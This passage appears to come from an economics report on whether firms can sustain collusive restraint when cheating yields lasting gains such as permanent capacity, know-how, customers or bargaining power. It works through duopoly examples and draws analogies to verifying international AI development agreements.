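Depreciation can also intensify competition. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* models an industry in which firms add and remove capacity in large units. In its examples, high depreciation tends to promote preemption races, in which each firm hurries to build before the other. One possible reason is that overbuilding is a less costly mistake when the surplus soon wears out. High depreciation also means that firms must keep investing to maintain their capacity, so each has frequent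 opportunities to build more than its share. The duopoly leaves out both problems because the cheat gets one advantage and cannot renew it.

For AI, how quickly a secret lead loses its value therefore matters as much as how long it takes to detect, though the rate of loss is hard to estimate for trained models.

### Why patience guarantees cooperation only in some games

The contrast between a lasting and a permanent advantage reflects a general result in game theory. A folk theorem for ordinary repeated games is, roughly, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any possible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. The players in such a game face the same choices in every period, whatever they did before, so a firm that cut its price last month can charge the old price today.

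A stochastic game drops this assumption by including a state, such as the firms' capital stocks, that affects what the players can earn and that their actions can change. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) proved that sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation in a large class of these games. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extended the result to players who see only noisy public signals of each other's actions, provided the signals are informative enough to tell one player's cheating from another's.

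Both results apply to irreducible games, in which no single player can make any state unreachable. More exactly, for any player and any two states, there must be a path from one state to the other. At each step, the other players must be able to act so that the next state has a positive probability, whatever that player does.

Irreducibility matters because it limits how long the effects of a breach can last. Suppose one player in a three-state game tries to keep it from reaching a given state, but from any state the others can ensure at least a 10% chance of reaching it within three periods. The average wait is then at most 30 periods. With δ = 0.999, the first 30 periods make up only about 3% of the game's value. As δ approaches 1, the starting state stops affecting what the players can achieve and what each can secure against the others, so a cheat can't make future punishment ineffective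 by changing the state.

A permanent plant violates this condition. Once the cheating firm owns a capacity of 0.428, the other firm cannot return the market to 1/4 each. As Fudenberg and Yamamoto explain, when part of the state is irreversible, a single breach can permanently change which outcomes are possible and what each player can secure. In the extreme case, the first move leads to a state that the players can never leave and in which their actions have no effect, so the game is equivalent to one played once, however long it formally continues.

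The definition also requires more than the ability to undo an asset. If the owner of a plant could scrap it but is free to keep it, the owner can prevent the game from returning to its earlier state, so the game is not irreducible. A game can still be irreducible if assets wear out in a way their owners can't prevent, as in Fudenberg and Yamamoto's example of a model in which firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it through "organizational forgetting". For an AI agreement, this suggests that being able to delete an illegally trained model would provide little reassurance unless the other side could make sure it was deleted.

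Irreducibility guarantees that players can sustain any agreement that benefits them all if they are patient enough. Without it, that guarantee is lost, but cooperation is still possible. In the duopoly, for example, the firms sustain partial restraint even though their plants are permanent.

Even when states change, they may change too slowly for these theorems to be a good guide. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) consider players who can act more and more often while their discount rate and the speed at which states change stay fixed. They prove a folk theorem for this case, but only after redefining which payoffs are possible and which each player can secure. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that some outcomes may be unattainable even though strategies exist that never leave any player with less than it could secure.

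The duopoly with depreciation shows why the distinction matters. If the interest rate is 5% a year and the cheat's advantage decays at 7% a year, the advantage covers about 42% of the value of the time after the response, whether the firms act once a month or once a day. Acting more often brings the per-period δ closer to 1, but it doesn't shorten the life of the advantage relative to how far ahead the firms look. Governments that could reconsider their AI policies every day would be in the same position if a secret lead took years to fade.

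Patience can even work against restraint when capacity lasts. Paha models firms that invest in capacity while demand changes unexpectedly, and finds that patient firms, those with a low discount rate, try to build a dominant position. This makes capacities unequal, which obstructs collusion. In Fagart's model, firms buy capacity at one price and can sell it only at a lower one. Two firms agree to keep their capacities unchanged, and if either one moves, both choose the competitive capacities for the new situation. Unless the firms start with very little capacity, greater patience makes this agreement harder to sustain, because the price of a new plant deters a patient firm less and the competitive outcome that follows is a mild punishment.

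Fagart also proves a folk theorem for a version of the model with a finite set of possible capacities. As firms become very patient (δ approaches 1), the starting capacities and the price of capacity stop mattering, and firms can sustain the same outcomes as in a market without capacity costs. This is possible because firms can reduce their capacity as well as expand it, and because the theorem allows punishments that drive a firm's profit down to zero, far below the competitive profit that limits the punishment in a simple trigger strategy.

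## Retaliation against a rival that is already ahead

In the permanent-plant example, full restraint fails because the innocent firm's most profitable response hardly hurts the cheat. Several economists have built models in which restraint survives even though investments last. In these models, the innocent firm's response costs the cheat more than the cheat gained by investing, and the innocent firm is usually better off responding than doing nothing.

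### The threat of a research race

Volker Nocke's *Underinvestment and Market Structure* (1998) studies firms whose spending on research and development (R&D) or advertising changes the market they will face later. It shows that firms can jointly keep their spending low by threatening to spend heavily if any one of them does. This threat can work even though the first firm to raise its spending gains a lasting strategic advantage. A revised version, *Collusion and dynamic (under-) investment in quality* (2007), appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics*.

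A small example, which is not Nocke's, shows how this can happen. The two firms in the duopoly now compete freely on output and agree only to hold back research. Each firm can run one research programme, which permanently lowers its unit cost by 0.1 and costs the equivalent of 0.04 per period. The second column of figures assumes that 30% of any cost reduction spills over to the rival, for instance because patents are weak.

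| Profit per period | No spillover | 30% spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if neither invests | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |
| The cheat, while only it has invested | 0.1200 | 0.1121 |
| The other firm, if it doesn't respond | 0.0900 | 0.1024 |
| Each firm, if the other firm responds by investing | 0.0944 | 0.1019 |

Without spillovers, the innocent firm responds because it earns 0.0944 by doing so and 0.0900 otherwise, so it doesn't need to make a sacrifice or keep a promise. Both firms then have permanently better technology, and the cheat earns less than it would have by complying. Restraint holds if δ^T is at least 0.35, where δ is the discount factor and T is the lag in periods. At δ = 0.95, it holds for lags of up to 20 periods, even though nobody can undo the research.

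With a 30% spillover, the innocent firm already gets part of the benefit without investing, and its own programme would help the cheat. Responding would earn it 0.1019, slightly less than the 0.1024 it gets by doing nothing. The cheat can therefore expect no response and keeps 0.1121 permanently. Restraint fails no matter how patient the firms are, even though both would be better off if neither invested.

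Nocke's result has the same pattern. Underinvestment equilibria exist when there are no spillovers or when patents protect inventions fully, and they disappear when spillovers are strong and patents weak. Weaker patents can therefore lead to more research, although economists usually expect them to discourage it. The example reproduces only part of this. If more than about 34% of the cost reduction spilled over, neither firm would want to invest alone, so no threat would be needed to deter it.

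Nocke also allowed new firms to enter, and found that underinvestment can persist whatever the size of the market or the cost of entry. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to information technology, where firms may delay research because they fear starting an "R&D war".

This suggests that leaks have two opposite effects on an AI agreement. If the methods behind a secret training run spread quickly, the cheating side gains a smaller lead. But the compliant side has less reason to pay for its own programme, so its threat to respond becomes less credible. Which effect is larger would depend on how much spreads and how expensive a response would be.

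### Stopping early

Capacity that takes time to build can also support a threat of this kind. Michael Spence published the standard model in 1979, and Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole reworked it in 1983. Two firms add capacity in a new market, and neither can remove what it has built. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx 2009) describes firms in this type of model as hurrying to build because a firm that gets ahead can discourage the other from investing. Demand never grows and capital never wears out, so investment eventually stops for good.

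Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can stop building before that point, at capacities where each would still like to expand if the other stayed put. Neither expands, because any addition would make the other resume building. Spence's firms, by contrast, choose their whole investment plan at the start and can't react to what the other builds.

In the duopoly, the outcome depends heavily on how quickly each firm sees the other's additions to capacity. Suppose both firms have stopped at a capacity of 1/4, the level that maximizes their joint profit, and neither can add more than 0.01 per period. If one resumes building, the other notices after T periods and then builds as fast as it can. Both continue until the firm that didn't cheat reaches its most profitable capacity, given the cheat's capacity.

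Let L be the cheat's lead when the innocent firm starts to build. The two firms build at the same speed from then on, so the lead stays the same. The innocent firm ends up with (1 − L)/3, the cheat with (1 + 2L)/3, and the cheat's final profit per period is

(1 + L − 2L²)/9.

If the innocent firm responds immediately, L is close to zero and the cheat's final profit is the competitive 1/9. After a lag of five periods, L is 0.05 and the final profit is 0.116, below the 0.125 from complying. The final profit reaches 0.125 only when L is 1/4. By then the cheat has doubled its capacity to 1/2, and the innocent firm no longer gains by expanding.

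Very patient firms can therefore sustain full restraint if the lag is shorter than 25 periods. At δ = 0.95, the cheat's extra profit along the way matters more, and firms can sustain restraint only if the lag is at most seven periods. If firms could build ten times as fast, even the most patient could tolerate a lag of only two periods. Plants are as permanent here as in the earlier example, but here the cheat cannot finish a large plant before its rival starts to respond.

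Novy-Marx reaches a similar conclusion about the value of quick information. In that model, two firms can invest like a single monopolist if each responds to the other's unexpected investment immediately by investing too. Novy-Marx warns that this arrangement may be unattractive because it depends critically on each firm seeing exactly what the other has done.

### Waiting together in a growing market

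*A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game under Uncertain Market Growth* (Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux, 2010) studies two firms that add capacity in large, permanent units while demand grows unpredictably. The firms never restrict how much they produce with the plants they have, so they can keep the price up only by delaying new plants.

Two patterns are possible. In preemption, one firm builds early and the other follows later. The fear of being second makes the first firm build so early that it gains nothing from leading. In tacit collusion, both firms wait and then build at the same time, later than either would have under preemption. Sometimes they never build at all. In this model, a wave of simultaneous construction is a sign of collusion, though an outsider might mistake it for fierce competition.

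A simple example, using the paper's formulas but different numbers, shows when waiting to build is stable. Two firms each have one plant, which makes one unit. The price is Y(1 − Q/6), where Q is total output and Y is a steadily growing level of demand, so each firm earns two-thirds of Y. If both built a second plant, the price would halve and each would still earn two-thirds of Y, so they would have wasted the cost of construction.

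A firm that builds alone raises its profit from 2Y/3 to Y, while the other firm's profit falls to Y/2. The other firm can get back to 2Y/3 by building too, but it waits until the extra Y/6 covers the interest on the cost of a plant. Once it builds, both firms earn 2Y/3 again, so the first firm can recover the cost of its own plant only from the extra profit it earned while it was ahead.

At an interest rate of 5% and demand growth of 1% a year, a firm that breaches at the best moment has about 40 years before the other firm follows, and its extra profit comes to 134% of the cost of the plant. At 3% growth, the other firm follows after about 26 years, and the extra profit covers only 93% of the cost. Restraint holds if demand grows at least half as fast as the interest rate, which here means at least 2.5% a year. Both firms see everything, so the delay comes only from the injured firm waiting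 until it is profitable to respond.

Unpredictable demand also helps sustain restraint. With average growth of only 1.5%, restraint would hold if demand typically varied by at least 14% a year. Boyer and colleagues explain that the benefits of waiting come mainly when demand is high, and volatility makes demand more likely to reach a given high level within a given time. They find that faster growth and a lower discount rate help for similar reasons.

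In this model, the firms can't collude if either has no capacity, because a firm with nothing to lose from a lower price has no reason to delay building. They can reach the most profitable joint delay only if they are the same size, and not always then, because a smaller firm wants to build sooner than a larger one.

A lead doesn't last forever either. When the firms invest at different times, the smaller one invests first because it loses less revenue on its existing plants when the price falls. This result is more encouraging than the permanent-plant example, but it depends on capacity coming in large, indivisible units. Once the larger firm has enough capacity, the smaller one can make full use of a new plant whatever the larger firm does.

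Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux (2011) point out in a later version of the paper, *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game without Commitment under Uncertain Market Expansion*, that patience can sustain restraint only up to a point. Investment eventually ends, and the firms then lose their ability to punish a breach. Restraint can last beyond that point only if both firms still have room for another profitable plant, because a firm with no use for more capacity cannot credibly threaten to build it.

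Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, lets firms add any amount of capital at any time, rather than in large units. If both firms build whenever the price reaches a fixed level, the only stable level is the one at which new capital just covers its cost. Waiting for a higher price would be pointless, because the other firm would build first. Steg calls this a "preemption trap".

The firms can avoid this problem by making the rule depend on how much capital each one has. In Steg's version, they invest when the price reaches the break-even level plus a premium, and the premium shrinks as the larger firm grows. A firm that builds too much therefore causes both to build sooner in future, which lowers the prices it will get. If the firms start at different sizes, only the smaller one builds until it has caught up. Because the firms react only to existing capital, they don't need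 to remember who cheated or agree on a separate punishment.

Steg's firms avoid a ruinous race but do not achieve the restraint of a cartel. If a 1% price rise reduces demand by 2%, the premium over the break-even price in Steg's equilibria is at most a third of that price. Novy-Marx's formulas give the same maximum price for two firms that compete in the ordinary way without fearing preemption, while a monopolist would wait for the price to reach twice the break-even level. Steg's model also assumes that the firms see each other's capital at every moment.

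### Idle plants as temptation and threat

A firm with spare capacity can respond without waiting to build. When discovery takes four periods and building takes six, as in the earlier example, spare capacity cuts the detection lag from ten periods to four. But the firm can also use its spare capacity to cheat.

When firms have little capacity, one that undercuts its rival can't serve many extra customers, but the rival can't punish it severely either. Economists have studied these two effects since Brock and Scheinkman (1985). In *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, Knittel and Lepore (2006) find that the cost of capacity determines which effect matters more. Firms hold a lot of capacity when it is cheap, to make punishment harsher, and little when it is expensive, which limits the gain from cheating.

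The next table applies their formulas for price competition to the duopoly's demand curve. Each firm charges 1/2, sells 1/4, and has already paid for its capacity. A firm that cheats charges slightly less and sells as much as it can. One period later, both firms return permanently to ordinary price competition.

| Capacity of each firm | Cheat's profit before the response | Average profit afterwards | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
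|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | No gain from undercutting |
| 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |

Collusion is hardest to sustain when firms have a small amount of spare capacity, because each firm can gain by cheating but can hardly punish a rival that cheats. Once spare capacity exceeds 1/2, adding more doesn't increase the temptation to cheat, because a cheating firm can already serve the whole market, but it still makes the punishment harsher.

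This fits a result in *Excess Capacity and Collusion* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986), an early version of a paper published in 1990. In its model, firms choose their capacity once and then collude on price for as long as the threat of competition allows. The firms have excess capacity in every equilibrium except those that match ordinary competition, and less collusion always comes with less excess capacity.

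Spare capacity may still break up a cartel in a way these models leave out. Nocke (1999), in *Industry structure and the dynamics of competition*, argues that they cover only whether members will obey the cartel's rules, not whether firms will want to belong to it. Once he takes that choice into account, large cartels can't survive when demand is low and excess capacity is high. Economists traditionally held this view before they began analysing cartels as repeated games.

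Unequal capacities weaken the threat of retaliation, a problem Compte, Jenny and Rey examined in 2002. In the duopoly, the required δ is 0.53 if the two firms split a total capacity of 1.5 equally. It rises to 0.62 if one has 1 and the other 0.5, even if they divide the cartel's profit in the way that makes cheating least attractive. The threat is weaker because the larger firm can still serve the customers who remain when the smaller firm sells everything it can make, and earn 0.063 per period. If the smaller firm had only 0.25, the larger could earn 0.141, more than the 0.125 it would get from an equal split of the cartel's profit.

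A firm that secretly builds capacity becomes the larger firm just when its rival has to punish it for cheating. A failing smaller firm is also a problem because, according to *A dynamic oligopoly with collusion and price wars*, collusion is hard to sustain when one of the firms will probably leave the market soon.

### How harsh the response must be

A firm could in principle respond to cheating by driving the cheat's profit to zero. In the original duopoly, where firms choose output, the cheat gains 1/64 in each of T periods and then loses its whole cartel profit of 1/8 per period. Restraint holds if

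(1/64) × (1 − δ^T) ≤ (1/8) × δ^T,

which simplifies to

δ^T ≥ 1/9.

The threshold was 9/17 when the punishment was ordinary competition. At δ = 0.95, the longest lag at which restraint is sustainable rises from 12 periods to 42. The new threshold is the same if the cheat has built a permanent plant, because the plant will earn nothing after discovery.

This retaliation would also leave the innocent firm with no profit. Against a plant of 3/8, for example, it would have to expand to 5/8 to drive the price down to the cost of capital, but its most profitable response is a plant half that size, which would earn it about 0.098 per period.

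When firms can cut output again after a harsh punishment, the return to higher prices can reward them for carrying it out, as under the "carrot and stick" rule. But a firm that builds a permanent plant to flood the market can't remove that capacity afterwards. The price stays low and the punisher gets no later reward, so a cheating firm that understood this would not believe the threat.

If each firm already holds enough idle capacity to supply the whole market, the threat becomes believable. Ordinary price competition then drives both firms' profits to zero, and neither can do better by charging more. But the cheat can also use its idle capacity, which raises its gain before discovery from 1/64 to 1/8 per period. The threshold for δ^T becomes 1/2, hardly better than the original 9/17.

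Retaliation against a permanent plant may not need to be nearly so harsh. The innocent firm could expand just far enough beyond its most profitable capacity to make cheating unprofitable. The table shows the size of this extra expansion and what it costs the innocent firm at δ = 0.95. The figures come from the permanent-plant example and assume the cheating firm chooses its best plant knowing that the response will be tougher.

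| Lag in periods | Extra capacity, relative to the most profitable response | Profit the innocent firm gives up after responding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 83% | 69% |

With a lag of ten periods, the innocent firm would have to build only about 5% more capacity than is most profitable for it, and would lose about 0.2% of its profit. The loss is small because a slight departure from the most profitable capacity hardly changes a firm's own profit, while every extra unit lowers the price the cheat gets for all of its output. With a lag of 40 periods, the cheat has already made most of its gains, and the punishment still to come would have to be severe.

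In the permanent-plant example, the innocent firm has no reason to make even a small sacrifice once the cheat has built its plant. It would have to commit itself to retaliation beforehand, perhaps by ordering equipment or signing contracts that it could not cancel. A government might pass a law or fund a standby programme for the same purpose, though that is an inference from a very simple market.

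In Novy-Marx's model, the smaller firm has a reason to retaliate when the market is growing or capital wears out, because the firms then keep competing over future investments. The smaller firm builds more than its ordinary best response because otherwise the larger one would take those opportunities first. This makes an early lead unprofitable. The larger firm has to take the smaller one's investment seriously because it can't be undone, so permanence here helps the firm that is behind. Novy-Marx concludes that a firm can permanently hold a rival back by overbuilding only under the unrealistic assumptions that demand never changes and capital never depreciates, both of which the permanent-plant example makes.

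### Why full restraint survives in some of these models

Patient firms can sustain full restraint only if a firm that cheats earns less after retaliation than the 1/8 it would earn by complying. Nothing in the permanent-plant example holds the cheat's profit below that level.

A limit on how fast a cheating firm can build keeps retaliation effective if the other firm sees the construction early enough. The detection lag must be short compared with the time needed to gain a decisive lead, and the asset's lifespan matters much less. By this reasoning, an AI agreement would be more secure if the most capable systems required many months of training that inspectors could detect in the first few weeks. It would be less secure if a country could finish a decisive training run before anyone noticed it.

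Restraint can also survive if a lead doesn't discourage the other firm from investing. In the permanent-plant example, the innocent firm's best response shrinks as the cheat's plant grows, but in the research example without spillovers and in the growing market with large plants, its best response is to match the cheat. In *Investment and market dominance*, Athey and Schmutzler (2001) study industries like the permanent-plant example, where one firm's investment makes investing less attractive to the other, and examine when a leader extends its advantage. They note that the leader may fail to do so if its investments are less effective than those of the firms behind it.

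The firm must also be able to afford the response and find it worthwhile. A firm that has fallen too far behind, or has no profitable use for more investment, can't credibly threaten to retaliate. This is why Nocke's result fails with strong spillovers, and why firms of similar size find it easier to restrain each other.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the firms may race. In Steg's model, firms can earn positive returns, but the preemption trap is also an equilibrium. Boyer and colleagues find that a preemption equilibrium always exists when further investment is profitable for both firms. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* finds a similar variety of outcomes and concludes that firms' expectations of each other are key to whether a race begins. In its results, firms often race early and build excess capacity before a long period of coordinating their capacity. Coordination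 that came so late would be of little use to an AI agreement meant to prevent the early race.

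## Lasting gains in skill, customers and bargaining position

A cheating firm can keep more than a plant. Producing more gives it experience that lowers its later costs, and selling more wins it customers, some of whom stay when prices are equal again. Capital can also strengthen a firm's claim to a share of the cartel's profit, so members may overbuild even if nobody breaks the price agreement.

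### Experience

Learning by doing means that a firm's costs fall as its cumulative output rises. *Collusive Market Structure Under Learning-By-Doing and Increasing Returns* (Mookherjee and Ray, 1991) finds that learning does not make it harder for a given number of firms to fix prices and share a market, even though a firm that secretly produces more also becomes the cheaper producer. Economies of scale, which lower costs in the same period that output rises, always make this harder.

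A simple example, constructed for this report, shows how both results can arise. Buyers want one unit per period in total and will pay up to 1 for it. Of two firms, the one with the lower price makes all the sales, and they split sales equally if their prices match. Let m be each firm's initial margin at a price of 1. Firms learn only in the first period. A firm that serves the whole market in that period lowers its later unit cost by λ, and one that serves half of it lowers its cost by λ/2.

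If both comply, each earns m/2 in the first period and m/2 + λ/4 in every later one. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival in the first period earns m, and from then on its unit cost is lower than its rival's by λ. In ordinary price competition the rival won't sell below its own cost, so the cheat can charge just under that and earn λ per period permanently. Restraint then requires

δ ≥ 1/(2 − 1.5λ/m).

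The rival could respond more harshly by offering to sell at the cheat's new, lower cost. The cheat would have to match that price to keep its customers, and would make no profit. The rival would then sell nothing, so it would lose money only if the cheat let it have the sales. The table compares the two responses and adds a case in which the cost reduction comes from scale.

| λ as a share of m | Required δ with learning and ordinary competition | Required δ with learning and the harsher response | Required δ with economies of scale and the harsher response |
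|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With the harsher response, learning has no effect on the threshold. The cheat gets no benefit from its lower cost, and both firms have more to lose because their costs also fall if they comply. Economies of scale still matter because the cheat benefits from them before its rival can respond.

Asmat (2016), in *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, finds learning less favourable to collusion than Mookherjee and Ray do. In this model, firms choose output and respond to cheating with ordinary competition, so a firm that cheats benefits from its lower cost during the punishment. Each firm has finished learning to make an old product and is still learning to make a new one. If the new product is no more profitable than the old one when collusion begins, firms must be more patient to collude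 on the new one. The result may differ from Mookherjee and Ray's mainly because the punishment differs, as in the example.

Asmat tests the idea on a cartel that fixed the prices of DRAM, a type of computer memory chip, for much of the period from 1999 to 2002. In the cartel's first phase, the price of the oldest of three chip generations rose by up to 25%, while the prices of the two newer ones fell. Members' output of the oldest chip fell by about 46% relative to firms outside the cartel, though part of this gap probably reflects expansion by the outsiders. Asmat finds no significant relative fall in members' output of the newer chips.

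The newest chip also shows possible signs of cheating. Firms that start making a generation of DRAM early usually remain its largest producers. The correlation between order of entry and later size was between 0.65 and 0.83 for the other five generations that Asmat plots, but only 0.43 for the newest cartel chip, which could mean that some members secretly overtook others. However, the trial record contains no specific instance of cheating, and members may have expanded output of the new chips to stop outsiders from gaining a foothold.

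By the logic of the example, know-how from a secret AI training run would weaken an agreement more if the other side's response could not stop the developers from benefiting from it.

### Customers

A switching cost is whatever a buyer loses by changing suppliers, such as the time needed to learn a new system. Because of switching costs, a firm that secretly undercuts its rivals can keep some of its new buyers even after the rivals match its price. In *Revisiting Dynamic Duopoly with Consumer Switching Costs*, Padilla (1993) concluded that switching costs soften ordinary price competition but make tacit collusion harder, because they make the punishment for undercutting less severe. In the version published in 1995, Padilla concluded only that they may make it harder. Anderson, Kumar and Rajiv (2004) later corrected an error in the article's analysis of low switching costs, but its conclusions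 about collusion still held.

In Padilla's model, one unit of new buyers arrives each period and stays for two periods. New buyers choose the cheaper firm. Old buyers stay with their previous supplier unless the other firm's price is lower by more than the switching cost, c. If buyers will pay up to 1, two colluding firms both charge 1, share the buyers and earn 1 each per period.

When c is above 0.25, a cheat does best by charging slightly less than 1. It wins all the new buyers, keeps its half of the old ones and earns 1.5. In the price war that follows, the new buyers it won have become old buyers who are reluctant to leave. If c is large, the cheat's profit during the price war averages 2/(2 + δ) per period in present value, so restraint requires

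1 ≥ 1.5(1 − δ) + 2δ/(2 + δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. Without switching costs, the cheat would take every buyer for one period, earn 2, and then earn nothing, and a δ of 1/2 would be enough.

The price war is mild partly because a firm with captive buyers would rather charge them a high price than compete for new ones. The cheating firm also enters the price war with all the captive buyers. If it entered with none, a δ of 0.56 would be enough to deter cheating, so the customers it has won raise the threshold by about 0.1.

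Small switching costs have the opposite effect and help the cartel, because a cheating firm must cut its price by the switching cost, c, to win its rival's old buyers, which makes cheating less profitable. Solving Anderson and colleagues' equations shows that the required δ falls from 0.50 with no switching costs to about 0.42 when c is 0.25, then returns to 0.50 when c is about 0.43. Beyond that point customer loyalty hurts the cartel, and the required δ reaches 0.67 when c is above about 0.63.

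The pattern depends on the model. Roig (2020) studies a related friction, the cost of buying from a less preferred firm, and finds that collusion is harder with a small cost than with none. Padilla's model also assumes that buyers consider only the current period. Anderson and colleagues show that the equilibrium no longer holds if buyers look ahead, because they would expect the firm with the lower price today to charge more tomorrow.

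Buyers who look ahead may also realise that their own choice of supplier can end the cartel. In *Collusive equilibria with switching costs*, a large buyer expects that switching to a cheating firm will trigger retaliation and therefore lower prices. It is willing to switch even if that firm charges a high price, so the firm doesn't need to compensate it for the cost of switching.

In AI, the equivalent would be companies or allied governments that come to depend on the cheating side's systems. This gain is probably smaller than the others while the cheating lasts, since it is hard to win many users for a secret model.

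### Capital as bargaining power

The gains so far come from breaking an agreement. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, study firms that keep to a price agreement but compete in something it doesn't cover. Their firms bargain in every period over prices and market shares while each builds up capital, which can mean plants, goodwill or technical skill. A firm's capital K changes according to

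change in K = investment − depreciation.

More capital strengthens a firm's bargaining position because it would do better if the talks failed. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two firms' profits without an agreement, and J their joint profit with one. If the firms can pay each other and split the gain from agreeing equally, firm 1 receives

r₁ + (J − r₁ − r₂)/2 = J/2 + (r₁ − r₂)/2.

Firm 1 therefore gets half of J, plus half of the difference between what it and firm 2 would each earn without an agreement. An investment can pay off for firm 1 just by reducing what firm 2 would earn without an agreement.

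Fershtman and Muller find an equilibrium in which the price agreement lasts forever despite this rivalry. Rapid investment is prohibitively expensive in their model, so a firm has the same capital immediately after breaking the agreement as it had before. With that capital, it earns more by colluding on price than by competing. Its rivals also respond instantly, so it has no time to profit in secret. There are also equilibria in which the agreement breaks down, but a firm loses nothing by deciding never to be the first to break it.

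Fershtman and Muller show that two firms build up more total capital in the long run under a price agreement than under open rivalry if and only if each firm's gain from the agreement rises with its own capital. A cartel that sets quotas in proportion to capacity gives its members a direct incentive to add capacity. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (2024) includes such a rule in a model of container shipping and finds that it changes how much firms invest.

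The duopoly shows how wasteful the rule can be. Suppose a unit of capacity costs g per period whether or not the firm uses it, and production costs nothing more. The cartel sells 1/2 a unit at a price of 1/2 and divides the revenue of 1/4 in proportion to capacity. Firm 1 earns

(1/4) × K₁/(K₁ + K₂) − gK₁,

and firm 2's profit has the same form. Each firm's best choice, given the other's, is K = 1/(16g), as long as g is at most 1/4. Each therefore spends 1/16 per period on capacity, half of its revenue, whatever capacity costs.

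If g is 0.1, each firm builds 0.625 units of capacity, and together they can produce two and a half times what the cartel sells. Each earns 0.0625 after paying for its plant. With no price agreement, each would have built 0.3 and earned 0.09. But once the plants are permanent, ending the agreement would reduce each firm's revenue from 0.125 to 0.111, so neither has a reason to leave. The agreement lowers profits here, whereas Fershtman and Muller expect price agreements to raise them even after the cost of investment.

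An AI agreement could create the same incentive even if no one violated it. If it set each country's training limit in proportion to its stock of AI chips, both countries would have a reason to buy more chips than they could use.

### When a firm may leave the industry

A gain in quality or finances can also threaten a rival's survival. Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes allow for this in *A dynamic oligopoly with collusion and price wars*, where firms invest in product quality, enter and leave the industry, and may collude on price throughout. The state of the industry is the set of active firms and the quality of each one's product. Quality changes partly by chance, and investing raises a firm's chance of improvement.

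A firm that has fallen behind, or has recently entered with a poor product, may soon leave the market, so it has little to fear from later retaliation. This is one reason collusion is hard to sustain. In the original duopoly, with δ = 0.95 and a trigger strategy, a firm will cheat if its chance of leaving in each period is more than 44%.

The stronger firm is also tempted to cheat, because a price war might drive its rival out. A monopolist in the same market earns 1/4 per period, twice what each colluding firm gets. If the stronger firm were sure that its rival would leave and not be replaced, it would accept up to 13 periods without profit to become a monopolist. One firm's weakness can therefore lead both to break the agreement.

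In the simulations in *A dynamic oligopoly with collusion and price wars*, price wars occur only when the industry can collude. Prices are often higher when firms can collude, but firms also offer more and better products, and consumers are better off overall. Colluding on price leaves firms free to invest and increases the profit they can expect from investing. An AI agreement that restricted how companies sold or used AI, but not how they developed it, might likewise speed up development.

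*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) gives conditions under which patient firms cannot collude. Each firm's financial strength varies over time, and a run of low profits can bankrupt it permanently. Suppose each of two firms has a 60% chance of winning a price war when it is the stronger one. If both are very patient, each can secure about 60% of the monopoly profit by waiting until it is stronger and then attacking. Collusion cannot give both firms 60%, so in every equilibrium a price war starts almost at once and lasts until at most one firm is left.

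The weaker firm would promise its rival a larger share to avoid the fight, but it would break the promise once it became stronger. The stronger firm knows this and attacks while it still has the advantage. Wiseman cites a price war between New York steamboat lines in the 1820s, in which the better-financed line cut its fare to zero and gave its passengers dinner. This result holds only if no new firms can enter. If they can, collusion may be easier, because a surviving monopolist would be a more attractive target for an entrant than a group of firms.

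A decisive advance in AI might end a rivalry between governments as permanently as bankruptcy ends one between firms. If so, a government that discovered it was ahead, and expected its lead to fade, might prefer to use the lead rather than return to an agreement. Depreciation would then make restraint harder, the opposite of its effect in the permanent-plant example.

### The terms of a second agreement

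A trigger strategy threatens to end cooperation permanently, but after a breach both firms would usually prefer to restore it. When the gain from cheating is a flow, the injured firm can safely agree to restore cooperation after a short delay. In the original duopoly at δ = 0.95, with a one-period lag, two periods of competition are enough to deter cheating. The firms can then return to equal shares because the breach has not changed what either could earn without an agreement.

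A lasting gain in a stock such as capacity changes what each firm can demand in bargaining. In the permanent-plant example with a lag of ten periods, the firm that cheated ends up with a capacity of 0.428 and the other with 0.286. Suppose capital costs 0.2 per unit per period and the firms agree to leave some capacity idle. Selling 0.6 instead of 0.714 raises their joint profit from 0.204 to 0.217.

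| Profit per period | Cheat | Innocent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| After discovery, with no new agreement | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| New agreement that splits the extra profit equally | 0.129 | 0.088 |
| New agreement with quotas based on capacity | 0.130 | 0.087 |

Under either new agreement, the cheat earns more than it did before it cheated. The innocent firm earns much less than it originally did, but it still does better by signing than by refusing, so it can't credibly threaten never to forgive. If the cheat expects an equal split of the extra profit as soon as its rival responds, its overall gain from cheating rises from about 3% to at least 6% of the profit from complying.

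Tougher terms help only a little. The innocent firm cannot insist on equal shares, because the cheat would reject any offer of less than about 58% of sales and do better with no agreement. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a result by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin that firms can often punish a suspected cheat by transferring some of its market share to the others. This usually costs less than a price war, but the cheat has to prefer it to leaving the cartel, and a permanent plant makes leaving more attractive.

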